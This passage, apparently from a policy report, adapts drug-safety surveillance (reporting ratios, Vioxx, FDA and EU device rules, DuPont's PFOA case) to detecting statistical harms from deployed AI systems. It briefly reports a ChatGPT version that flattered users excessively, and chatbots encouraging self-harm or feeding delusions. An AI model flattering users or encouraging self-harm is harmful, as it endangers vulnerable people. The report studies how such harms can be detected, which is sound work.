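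The EU also tried a slower duty for less urgent patterns. From February 2018, companies selling certain medicines had to search EudraVigilance and notify regulators of signals that needed further analysis. They had 30 days from "Day 0", the day they finished their own assessment. For a single case, the clock started when the company received the facts.

The Commission abolished the notification duty in August 2025. Companies must still use the database, but EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) tells them to handle signals through their own procedures, update the product information where necessary and discuss the signals in their periodic safety reports. The Commission attributes the change to experience with the pilot but gives no figures. Regulators search the same database themselves, which limits what they lose. AI regulators could not safely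 drop such a duty, because the decision records that would reveal a pattern usually stay with the provider and its customers.

### Comparing one drug's reports with all the others

A database of reports does not show how many people took a drug without any trouble. *Disproportionality analysis* gets around this by asking whether a particular event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. Suppose a database contains 500 reports on drug A and 20,000 on other drugs:

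| | Reports that mention the event | Other reports | Total | Share mentioning the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 480 | 500 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 | 1% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = (20 / 500) / (200 / 20,000) = 4

If the reports on drug A had mentioned the event as often as the other reports did, about 5 of the 500 would have included it. Twenty did, so someone should read them.

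Evans, Waller and Davis proposed the customary cut-offs in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (2001). A drug and an event deserve a closer look if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. A value of 4 or more occurs by chance a little less than 5% of the time. Drug A's chi-squared is about 39.

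Evans and colleagues tried the method on British reports about 15 new drugs, and 481 combinations of a drug and an event passed all three cut-offs. Of these, 339 were known side effects, 62 probably came from the illness being treated, and the other 80 needed further evaluation. The known side effects show that the method can find real harms. But if passing the cut-offs amounted to awareness of a harm, companies would have to report a great deal that regulators already knew.

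Some analysts prefer the *reporting odds ratio*, which compares the odds of the event instead of its share:

(20 / 480) / (200 / 19,800) ≈ 4.1

For rare events, the two ratios are almost the same. The odds ratio is easier to use in statistical models that adjust for differences such as patients' ages. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the odds ratio is. For drug A, the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.6. If drug A had only 75 reports and 3 of them mentioned the event, the odds ratio would still be 4.1, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 13.

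Small counts can produce misleadingly high ratios of observed to expected reports. If 0.01 reports would be expected by chance and one arrives, the ratio is 100. Bate and colleagues (1998), working with the World Health Organization's database, and DuMouchel (1999), working with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's), developed Bayesian methods that pull such ratios towards 1 when there is little data. A simplified version of Bate's approach adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number, which reduces the single report's ratio from 100 to about 3. If there were 100 reports and one was expected, the ratio would also start at 100 but would fall only to 67.

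Analysts can set aside a high ratio if there is a good explanation for it, and they can pursue a case without a high ratio. EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, which regulators review whatever the statistics show. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. This is sensible because a single report of a common illness is poor evidence, but it means the list does not help regulators detect a drug that causes extra heart attacks.

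### Where report counts mislead

Most side effects never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, the 20 reports about drug A might represent anywhere from about 110 to 1,000 patients. The median under-reporting rate for specific serious reactions was lower, but still 85%.

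If doctors left the same proportion of every event unreported for every drug, the PRR would not change. In practice, they are more likely to report a strange rash in a healthy 30-year-old than a heart attack in a 70-year-old smoker, because the heart attack already has an obvious explanation. Reporting therefore works worst for harms that look most like ordinary illness.

Publicity, by contrast, increases the number of reports. In 2007, patients in New Zealand began receiving a reformulated thyroid medicine with the same active ingredient. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) recounts that the old tablets had produced 14 reports in 30 years, whereas the new ones produced more than 1,400 in 18 months, roughly a 2,000-fold rise in the yearly number. Tests found no fault that could explain the rise, and reports increased with media coverage. EMA's standard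 requires companies to process such reports like any others, and it lists lawsuits as another cause of sudden surges. After the publicity about chatbots and suicide, a rise in complaints to an AI provider could reflect more harm, more attention to the harm, or both.

Reports about another drug can also hide a signal, an effect statisticians call *masking*. Suppose 1,000 new reports arrive about an old drug that is well known for causing the event in the example, and 800 of them mention the event. The share for all drugs other than A then rises from 1% to almost 5%, and drug A's PRR falls from 4 to 0.8 even though the reports about drug A haven't changed. Analysts can remove the old drug and repeat the calculation, but they first have to identify it.

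The most basic weakness is the lack of a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Suppose a million people take drug A and a million similar people take drug B, and each drug has 20 reports of heart attacks. Drug B also causes nausea in many people, so it has 2,000 reports in all, while A has 500. Heart attacks make up 4% of A's reports and 1% of B's. Drug A therefore has a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4 compared with B, even though both drugs have the same number of reported heart attacks per user.

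The PRR is therefore not a relative risk and should not be used to calculate the probability of causation. A high ratio can justify an investigation, but researchers need a trial or a study with a comparison group to find out whether the drug's users have more heart attacks than comparable people.

### When did Merck know about Vioxx?

Merck, an American drug company, started selling the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999 under the name Vioxx. It withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 because a trial had shown that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues (2005, *The Lancet*) studied Californian patients and estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Hardly any of the people affected could prove that the drug had caused their disease.

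The decisive evidence came from trials, and people still disagree about when it became strong enough:

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| March 2000 | Merck receives the first results of VIGOR, a trial comparing rofecoxib with another painkiller, naproxen |
| End of 2000 | In a later analysis of the trials available by then, rofecoxib more than doubles the risk of a heart attack |
| April 2001 | A Merck analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss finds 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo |
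| June 2001 | In another later analysis, of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, rofecoxib raises the risk of blood-clot events or death by 35% |
| September 2004 | Merck stops a trial in which rofecoxib nearly doubles the risk compared with placebo |

In the VIGOR trial, about 4,000 people took rofecoxib and about 4,000 took naproxen. Twenty people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The article Merck's researchers published in November 2000 counted only 17 of the 20. In 2005, the journal's editors complained that at least two of the researchers had known about the other three in time to include them. The researchers replied that those three heart attacks happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems.

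Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib did no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But for that to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of every 20 heart attacks, and aspirin prevents well under half. Merck's own scientists had also considered that rofecoxib might be the cause. On 9 March 2000, the head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and that they came from the way rofecoxib worked. Merck later said that this was a first reaction and that results from placebo-controlled trials had reassured him.

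Those results gave Merck its best argument. In a pooled analysis that Merck scientists helped to write, Konstam and colleagues (2001) found no increase in risk compared with placebo. The relative risk was 0.84, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 1.38, so the analysis could not rule out an increase of more than a third.

The analysis for the end of 2000 comes from *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni and colleagues, 2004), which found a relative risk of 2.3 based on 52 heart attacks and argued that Merck should have withdrawn the drug years earlier. Merck objected to the choice of trials and to combining trials that compared rofecoxib with different treatments. The estimate for June 2001 comes from Ross and colleagues (2009), who looked only at placebo-controlled trials. The argument about naproxen therefore doesn't affect this estimate, but its confidence interval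 only just excluded no increase in risk. Both teams did their calculations after the withdrawal, when they knew what to look for.

The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials do not have this weakness, because Merck did the calculation at the time. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), who had seen internal documents as experts for people suing Merck, reported that the company did not promptly give that analysis to the FDA. The analysis it sent in July 2001 largely left out people who had died after they stopped taking the drug, and showed 29 deaths against 17. Merck denied concealing the risk.

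Merck's date of awareness depends on the standard used. Scolnick's email is good evidence of suspicion in March 2000, and VIGOR made harm at least a reasonable possibility. Harm became an established finding only in September 2004, four and a half years later. Reasonable certainty is harder to date, but mid-2001 is more plausible than 2004, because by mid-2001 Merck had two separate warnings and the data and staff to combine them.

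An earlier date of awareness would not necessarily have protected patients. Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in 2000, and an FDA committee discussed them in February 2001, but the drug's label did not mention the heart attacks until April 2002. A 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped here, because the FDA already had the results. It might have helped with the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, because the FDA would have seen Merck's less favourable analysis in the spring of 2001.

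When investors sued Merck for fraud in November 2003, Merck argued that they were too late because they should have discovered the relevant facts more than two years earlier. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010). VIGOR had been public, but the investors also needed facts suggesting that Merck had deceived them on purpose. A company can thus argue that outsiders should have recognised a risk when its own experts had not. Merck settled most of the patients' lawsuits for $4.85 billion in 2007 without admitting fault.

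### A US rule for clinical trials

The FDA has since required companies to report harms that appear only when groups are compared. Under 21 CFR 312.32, in force since 2011, a company that runs a drug trial must report a serious and unexpected reaction if there is evidence that the drug caused it. If the event is rare and often caused by drugs, such as severe liver injury, one case can be enough. If the event is common among the patients anyway, the evidence can be an *aggregate analysis* showing that it occurs more often in the group taking the drug than in a control group. The company must tell the FDA and the trial's doctors within 15 days.

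Under this rule, the case-by-case argument about the AI tool for patients with chest pain would no longer apply. The provider would send one report comparing the 60 heart attacks among patients assessed with the tool with the 40 among those assessed without it. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive, and the regulator could decide how much weight to give it.

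The rule also spares regulators uninformative reports. Jarow and colleagues checked 160 urgent reports from cancer-drug trials for *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016) and found only 22 informative. Many companies were still sending single cases that nobody could interpret without a comparison. An AI regulator that asked for a report of every heart attack after a wrong score would probably also receive mostly uninformative ones.

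To comply with a similar rule, an AI provider would need a comparison group, a list of the harms to count, and someone with the authority to look at the results while the system is in use. This would be feasible for a provider that introduces its tool at some hospitals earlier than at others, but much harder for the provider of a chatbot that anyone can already use. The FDA accepts historical controls, so the provider could compare users with similar people from earlier years, but many other things may have changed since then.

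The rule's weakness is that the 15 days start when the company *determines* that the information qualifies, which gives the company the same control over timing that companies have under the SEC's cybersecurity rule. The FDA limits this control by requiring companies to review all safety information promptly. A regulator for AI could go further and start the reporting period when the figures become available.

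For medicines already on sale, however, the FDA stopped requiring companies in 1997 to report urgently when a known serious side effect became more frequent, because those reports had done little to reveal safety problems early. Companies had been counting side effects that people reported voluntarily, and those counts rise and fall with sales and publicity. In a trial, the company knows how many people took the drug and has a control group. An aggregate reporting duty for AI should therefore apply to rates with a known denominator, such as wrong scores per 10,000 patients, and not to the number of complaints.

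### Trend reporting for medical devices

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of devices already on the market to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. They must report an increase only if it could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and has led or could lead to unacceptable risks. Manufacturers state in advance how often they expect such incidents, how they will test for an increase and over what period.

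Suppose the provider of the chest-pain tool expects that in 20 of every 10,000 assessments, the tool will give a badly wrong score and a doctor will notice in time. One quarter, this happens 32 times in 10,000 assessments. If the true rate were still 20, the probability of seeing 32 or more would be below 1%. No patients were harmed, but a busy doctor may soon miss one of these errors, so the provider would probably have to report the trend. Article 73 of the AI Act would not require it to report such near misses.

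Article 88 applies less clearly to the 60 heart attacks. It covers serious incidents only if they are expected side effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified. Another article deals with the rest one by one. A missed diagnosis is not a side effect in the usual sense, so a provider could have to report a rise in harmless errors but have no clear duty to report a rise in heart attacks. A version of Article 88 for AI should cover both.

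Its main attraction for AI is that the date of awareness could be calculated. In the hiring example, the company could have stated in advance that it expected to reject 60% of applicants aged 50 or over. A monthly test at the usual 5% level would have shown a significant increase at the end of April, when the company rejected 324 out of 500. A quarterly test would have missed the small rise from January to March and detected the larger one at the end of June. Either way, an inspector could work out the date from the plan and the figures, without asking what people at the company had suspected.

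Article 88 only partly achieves this, because it sets no deadline in days and a manufacturer can argue that a significant increase does not affect the balance of benefits and risks. For a hiring tool, that balance would be hard to define, since the employer gets the benefit and the rejected applicants bear the risk. An AI rule would need to specify how large a gap must be reported and within how many days.

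The manufacturer also chooses the expected rate. If the hiring company had written in its plan that it expected to reject 66% of older applicants, June's 68.2% would not have been a significant increase. An independent body reviews the technical documentation for medical devices in the higher risk classes, and it can object to an expected rate that is set too high. Under the AI Act, providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. If they had to report trends in the same way, nobody outside the company would routinely check the expected rate before the system went on sale.

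## What data an AI provider needs to see a statistical harm

A trend rule like Article 88 works only if somebody can calculate the rate it refers to. Drug regulators have been assembling the data for such calculations since the 1960s. AI providers have better records than drug regulators of some things and no records of others:

| What a signal needs | What a drug regulator has | What an AI provider has |
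|---|---|---|
| People who recognise and report the harm | Doctors, pharmacists and patients who know which medicine the patient took | Complaints from some users, and very few from people who don't know that an AI system assessed them |
| A count of the people exposed | Estimates from sales and prescriptions | Exact logs of its own service, but often no figures from customers who build on it |
| A comparison group | Trials, and health records of people who took another medicine or none | Tests that give different versions to different users |
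| A stable product | The same active ingredient for decades | A model that may change several times a year |
| Outcomes | Hospital and death records in some countries | Usually only what happens inside the system |

### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these are roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

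Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that OpenAI's safety staff analysed a statistical sample of conversations. The staff used detailed written descriptions of what counts as a sign of distress, which outside clinicians had reviewed. OpenAI warned in a post that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures considerably. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would give a figure of 0.15%. If an update to the detector doubled the wrong flags, the figure would rise to 0.22% although the users hadn't changed. The post does not give the error rates of OpenAI's own detector.

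OpenAI also cautioned that later figures might not be comparable with these. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the chatbot's replies improved in tests but gives no new estimate of how many users are in distress.

These figures are *prevalences*, meaning the share of a group that has a condition at a given time. A prevalence alone can't show whether the product raises or lowers the risk. The same 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning are compatible with very different effects:

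| Effect of ChatGPT | Users who would show signs without it | Users who show signs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.0 million | 1.2 million |
| None | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Protective | 1.4 million | 1.2 million |

Figures for the general population don't provide a reliable baseline for OpenAI's figure. In US government surveys, about 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. That is nine times OpenAI's figure, but it covers a year instead of a week, and people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell an interviewer. People in distress may also be more likely to use a chatbot.

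Asking about the chatbot's behaviour comes closer to measuring harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 14.7% of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is alarming if even roughly right, but the figure doesn't show how many of them did harm themselves, or how many would have done so anyway.

### What a comparison would show

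OpenAI already makes one useful kind of comparison through A/B testing, in which it gives candidate versions of ChatGPT to some users before an update and compares the results. In April 2025, people who received a version called HH preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH flattered users too much, but OpenAI released it on 25 April. After complaints, the company decided within two days to withdraw it.

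OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the test could not have shown whether HH made either more common. Counting these signs would have been feasible. If HH had raised the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of detecting the rise with about 1.1 million users in each group, at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups together would have made up less than 1% of its users.

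The company runs this experiment anyway to see which version people prefer, so counting signs of distress would not subject vulnerable people to a new one. The count would also let the company stop early if one version did worse.

The more serious problem is that signs of distress in a conversation are not injuries. If a new version is so cold that people stop confiding in it, the number of conversations showing distress will fall even if users are no safer. Deaths would be a better measure, but they are much rarer. At a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, detecting a relative risk of 1.2 would take about 5 million people in each group, followed for a year. OpenAI also doesn't routinely learn which of its users have died.

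Comparing versions of a product also can't reveal a harm that all the versions share. For that, the provider needs data on people who don't use the product, or who use it much less. In a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also have used it more. A one-time survey, such as *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, has the same problem. A provider could get better evidence by offering a new feature to randomly chosen users a few months before releasing it to everyone else.

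### Who notices the harm

A job applicant rejected by an AI model may not know that the employer used one, whereas a patient with a rash usually knows which tablets they took. The applicant also can't see that the model accepted similar but younger people. From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. This should make complaints more likely, although each applicant will still see only the decision about them.

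Chatbot users know they are using a chatbot, but the harm itself can keep them from recognising that they have been harmed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports that people submitted about mental-health harm linked to chatbots. It finds delusions in 102 of the reports and a loss of insight in 40.5% of all 185, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong. Four reports mentioned a suicide. Someone who has lost insight is unlikely to complain, so a relative or friend has to do it. The reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because the total number of users they were drawn from is unknown.

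Some of OpenAI's early warnings came from users who didn't think anything was wrong, so a count of complaints would have missed them. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent channel for reports about a particular AI system. Anyone affected by the system could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns, and act when a pattern met a preset condition, for example by returning to an earlier version of the model. The administrator could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator.

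Dai and colleagues' main precedent is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, but only an analysis of the combined reports established that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. By contrast, the US consumer-finance regulator handles complaints one at a time, forwarding each to the bank concerned. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns in the same data.

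The paper's closest AI example is a hospital system that collected doctors' comments on a tool for writing up appointments. The comments showed that the tool tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

The paper argues for such channels but does not test one, and Dai and colleagues know of none in mainstream use for AI. They acknowledge that people may not bother to report or may organise mass complaints, that a provider may ignore the results, and that independent administrators often run out of money. Some of them have developed a statistical test for deciding when such reports justify action. A reporting channel would probably work well for a chatbot that flatters everyone, but badly for a hiring model if the people it harms can't tell that it harmed them.

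Expert users don't fully solve this problem either. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 reports to the FDA about medical devices that use machine learning. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events, and 16% of the events involved actual harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) looked at reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the FDA's system is not good enough for judging their safety. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. One likely reason is that doctors can see when a scan is blurred but have no reason to report a wrong score that looks plausible.

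### Telling more harm from more use

If complaints about a chatbot double while its use triples, the chatbot has probably become safer per user. The provider of an online service can check this more easily than a drug company can, because it logs every session. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses such records to show that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. If heavy use causes harm, the average can hide it, since 2% of a million teenagers is still 20,000.

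Outsiders rarely have these logs. The framework that Mengesha and colleagues propose is meant for analysts who have to estimate use from public sources. It treats the amount of harm as the product of two numbers:

harm = exposure × harm per unit of exposure

The framework classifies a problem as *escalating* if exposure and harm per unit both rise, *mitigating* if exposure rises but harm per unit falls, *concentrating* if exposure falls but harm per unit rises, so that fewer people each face more harm, and *receding* if both fall. When the data are too poor to tell, the analyst should call the problem unclassifiable.

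The team applied this to US chatbot conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimated that the number of these conversations grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew more slowly, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to 33%. The team classified the problem as mitigating. Using a model that allowed for uncertainty, it put the probability of this classification at 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

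The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. The team applied OpenAI's 0.15% estimate from October 2025 to both years and to every company's chatbot, so the growth in exposure reflects only the growth in users. It took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's safety tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI states that the error rates in these tests do not represent normal use. The estimate of 4 million bad replies is therefore probably much too high, and the fall from 60% to 33% mostly restates OpenAI's improved test scores. The framework is sound, but a provider could apply it far better by measuring bad replies in its own logs, although this would still not count injuries.

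Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the way health authorities track epidemics. They sort types of incident into six phases:

- no evidence that it has occurred;
- rare;
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls;
- common and uncontrolled;
- common but controlled;
- rare because controls work.

They choose a phase by correcting incident counts for reporting delays, media attention and the amount of use, and then looking for lasting changes in the incident rate.

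They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven every year. Incidents drawn from press coverage were a poor substitute for these official reports. The monthly numbers from the two sources were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Press-reported incidents per mile appeared to fall over time, but the trend was weak and could have been due to chance.

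Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. They support this by showing that someone who knows the industry can identify important changes in deployment from press reports alone. This is weak evidence, because they identified the changes themselves and already had the official figures.

There are no official figures for deepfakes, so the team used 296 incidents from the press and measured exposure by how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. It found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, a year before the number of incidents surged. However, a bookmark doesn't show how many fakes someone makes. The method's standard rules classified deepfakes as common but controlled. The team changed this to uncontrolled because it saw no evidence that any measure had lastingly reduced the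 risk. That change may be right, but it is more a judgement about policy than a measurement.

The California data suggest that AI providers should have to report how much people use a system along with its incidents. Regulators would then not need to estimate exposure from bookmarks.

### A product that keeps changing

Someone who started using ChatGPT in early April 2025 and became ill in November could have talked to at least four versions. The default that spring was a version called GG. OpenAI replaced it with HH on 25 April, went back to GG days later, introduced GPT-5 in August and updated GPT-5 in October. By May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant. The median length of use was 12 months among the reports of chatbot-related harm that gave one, so many of these people must have used several versions.

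Reports about a drug can be pooled over decades because the drug stays the same. An AI system changes, so pooling a year of data may average a dangerous version with safer ones, while analysing each version separately may leave too few cases to detect a harm. The data are even harder to interpret when other companies build products on the provider's model, because they write their own instructions for it and can change them without telling the provider.

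Frequent changes to an AI system can help show whether a particular version caused harm, a little as stopping and restarting a drug can help show whether it caused a patient's symptoms. If signs of distress had risen after 25 April and fallen when OpenAI withdrew HH, this would have been good evidence that HH contributed to the distress. To use such evidence, a provider must record which model and instructions produced each conversation and measure distress the same way throughout.

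### Outcomes that the provider never sees

Some harms are visible only to someone who can link the system's output to what later happened to people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to select patients for a programme of extra care. They linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital to their health records. Among patients whose score was just high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

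The software predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for the programme from 18% to 47%. Patients could not have reported this, because they did not know that the programme existed or that they had narrowly missed selection. A provider that checked its predictions only against costs would have found nothing wrong either. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The necessary records already existed, but finding the bias required comparing the scores with illness instead of cost.

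More often, the necessary data is split between organisations. Suppose twenty hospitals each use the chest-pain tool to assess 500 patients, and 60 of these 10,000 patients have heart attacks, when 40 would be normal. The average hospital sees three heart attacks instead of two, which wouldn't stand out. The provider could spot the pattern by combining the hospitals' figures, but it receives the tool's scores without learning which patients later had heart attacks.

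Peter Embi proposed the name *algorithmovigilance* in 2021 for monitoring health-care algorithms for harmful effects, by analogy with pharmacovigilance. Balendran and colleagues (2024) discuss which drug-safety methods could be applied to algorithms, and Salwei and colleagues (2025) describe a monitoring system designed with staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. These works contain useful designs but little evidence yet that such monitoring finds harms earlier. Correct warnings can also look like errors, a problem that drug monitoring largely avoids. If a tool correctly warns of a heart attack and the doctor prevents it, the records show a warning with no heart attack.

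For chatbots, the outcomes are in health records that rarely mention the chatbot. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The number of such notes rose over time, though this could partly reflect staff asking about chatbot use more often. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the known cases as the tip of the iceberg, which is plausible because staff record chatbot use only if it comes up.

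*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found documented cases in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis at a US health system. This figure doesn't converge with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The study says it does, but its figure is a share of people already diagnosed with psychosis, while OpenAI's are shares of all ChatGPT users and all their messages.

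### The cost to privacy

Better data would require providers to examine more private conversations. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, a provider has to classify the conversations of about 256,000 users to estimate that share to within a tenth of its value, and almost all of those users will show no such signs. Software can do most of the classifying, but people have to check some of its decisions. If users know that strangers may read what they write, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, possibly including people it would have directed to a crisis line.

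OpenAI has limited some uses of this information. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. In May 2026, it also described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that help the chatbot respond in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes only for a limited time, which protects users but means that nobody can use them afterwards to study what happened to those people.

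Linking conversations to health records is even more intrusive. A company would learn who had been in hospital, or a health authority would learn who had discussed suicide with a chatbot, and a leak of the combined file could do great damage. The chest-pain tool requires less intrusion, because the hospital already holds both the score and the patient's record and could send the provider only totals.

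A chatbot provider could get similar totals through a national statistics office. It would send the office a list of users and the version each had received. The office would match the list to hospital and death records and return only the number of cases per version. Nordic countries already link health records for researchers under comparable safeguards. But the provider would need users' real identities, and many users have given it only an email address. Requiring everyone to identify themselves would improve the statistics but might drive away people who seek help from a chatbot because they can stay anonymous.

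## Harms that appear years after the decision

Providers delete some records to protect their users, but those records may be the only evidence if a harm comes to light ten years later. Harms can come to light late for three reasons.

Sometimes the harm itself occurs late. If a planning tool sets radiotherapy doses slightly too high, the extra cancers may take fifteen years to appear. A provider that finds the error after two years knows of a danger, but under a rule like Article 73 of the AI Act it would have nothing to report until the first cancers appeared.

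Sometimes the harm is immediate but people recognise it late. For example, a benefits agency might collect money that people do not owe and take five years to accept that it was wrong. The evidence exists throughout those years, so the date of awareness may fall long before the agency's admission, and the old cases are as reportable as the new ones.

Later research can show that old data contain evidence of a risk. Suppose a company's logs for 2027 show how long each person talked to its chatbot. In 2031, researchers establish that talking for more than four hours a day doubles the risk of psychosis, and the logs list 40,000 people who did so. It would be fairer to date the company's awareness to when a reasonably careful company would have heard of the research and checked its logs than to 2027, when nobody could have recognised the risk from the logs.

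Article 73 does not say whether a provider that learns of a new kind of harm must search its records for earlier cases.

### DuPont's unreported data

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when it obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. US consumer product law uses the same standard of certainty.

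EPA used this rule against the chemical company DuPont over PFOA, a chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. A settlement memorandum from December 2005, archived by EPA (2013), lists the main data:

| What DuPont held | Since | How EPA got it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests showing that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus | June 1981 | From an opposing lawyer, March 2001 |
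| Tests of local drinking water with more PFOA than DuPont's own guideline allowed | 1987, confirmed in 1988 and 1991 | From the same lawyer, March 2001 |
| Three studies of rats that inhaled related chemicals | July and August 1997 | From DuPont, December 2004 |
| Blood tests of twelve people living near the plant | Summer 2004 | From the same lawyer, September 2004 |

EPA also alleged that DuPont had failed to report blood tests of ten other residents. In a separate count under a waste law, it alleged that DuPont had left out the 1981 results when EPA asked in 1997 for all known toxicological information about PFOA.

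DuPont argued that the 1981 results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted, and did not prove a substantial risk. This is partly an argument about hindsight, since regulators were much more worried about PFOA in 2004 than in 1981. But EPA had no other human data on whether the chemical reached the fetus, and DuPont had started testing the women after its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in unborn rats. So the results were important by the standards of 1981. Recognising the importance of the drinking-water tests took even less hindsight, because by 1991 at the latest DuPont could compare them with its own limit of one part per billion.

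The theoretical maximum penalty for the 1981 data alone was about $184 million, based on nearly twenty years at $25,000 a day, later $27,500. EPA settled all eight counts for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on environmental projects. EPA feared that a five-year limit on penalties would bar most of the claim, or that a judge might consider the omission less disruptive than the agency did, which would have cut the maximum for the 1981 data to about $6 million. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) reports that a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA.

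A duty based on holding information can produce a lot of paperwork. During the negotiations, DuPont sent EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the contents and found only three studies that it thought DuPont should have reported, the ones on rats. But a company under such a duty cannot gain time by declining to draw a conclusion from its own test results.

### Testing a date for hindsight

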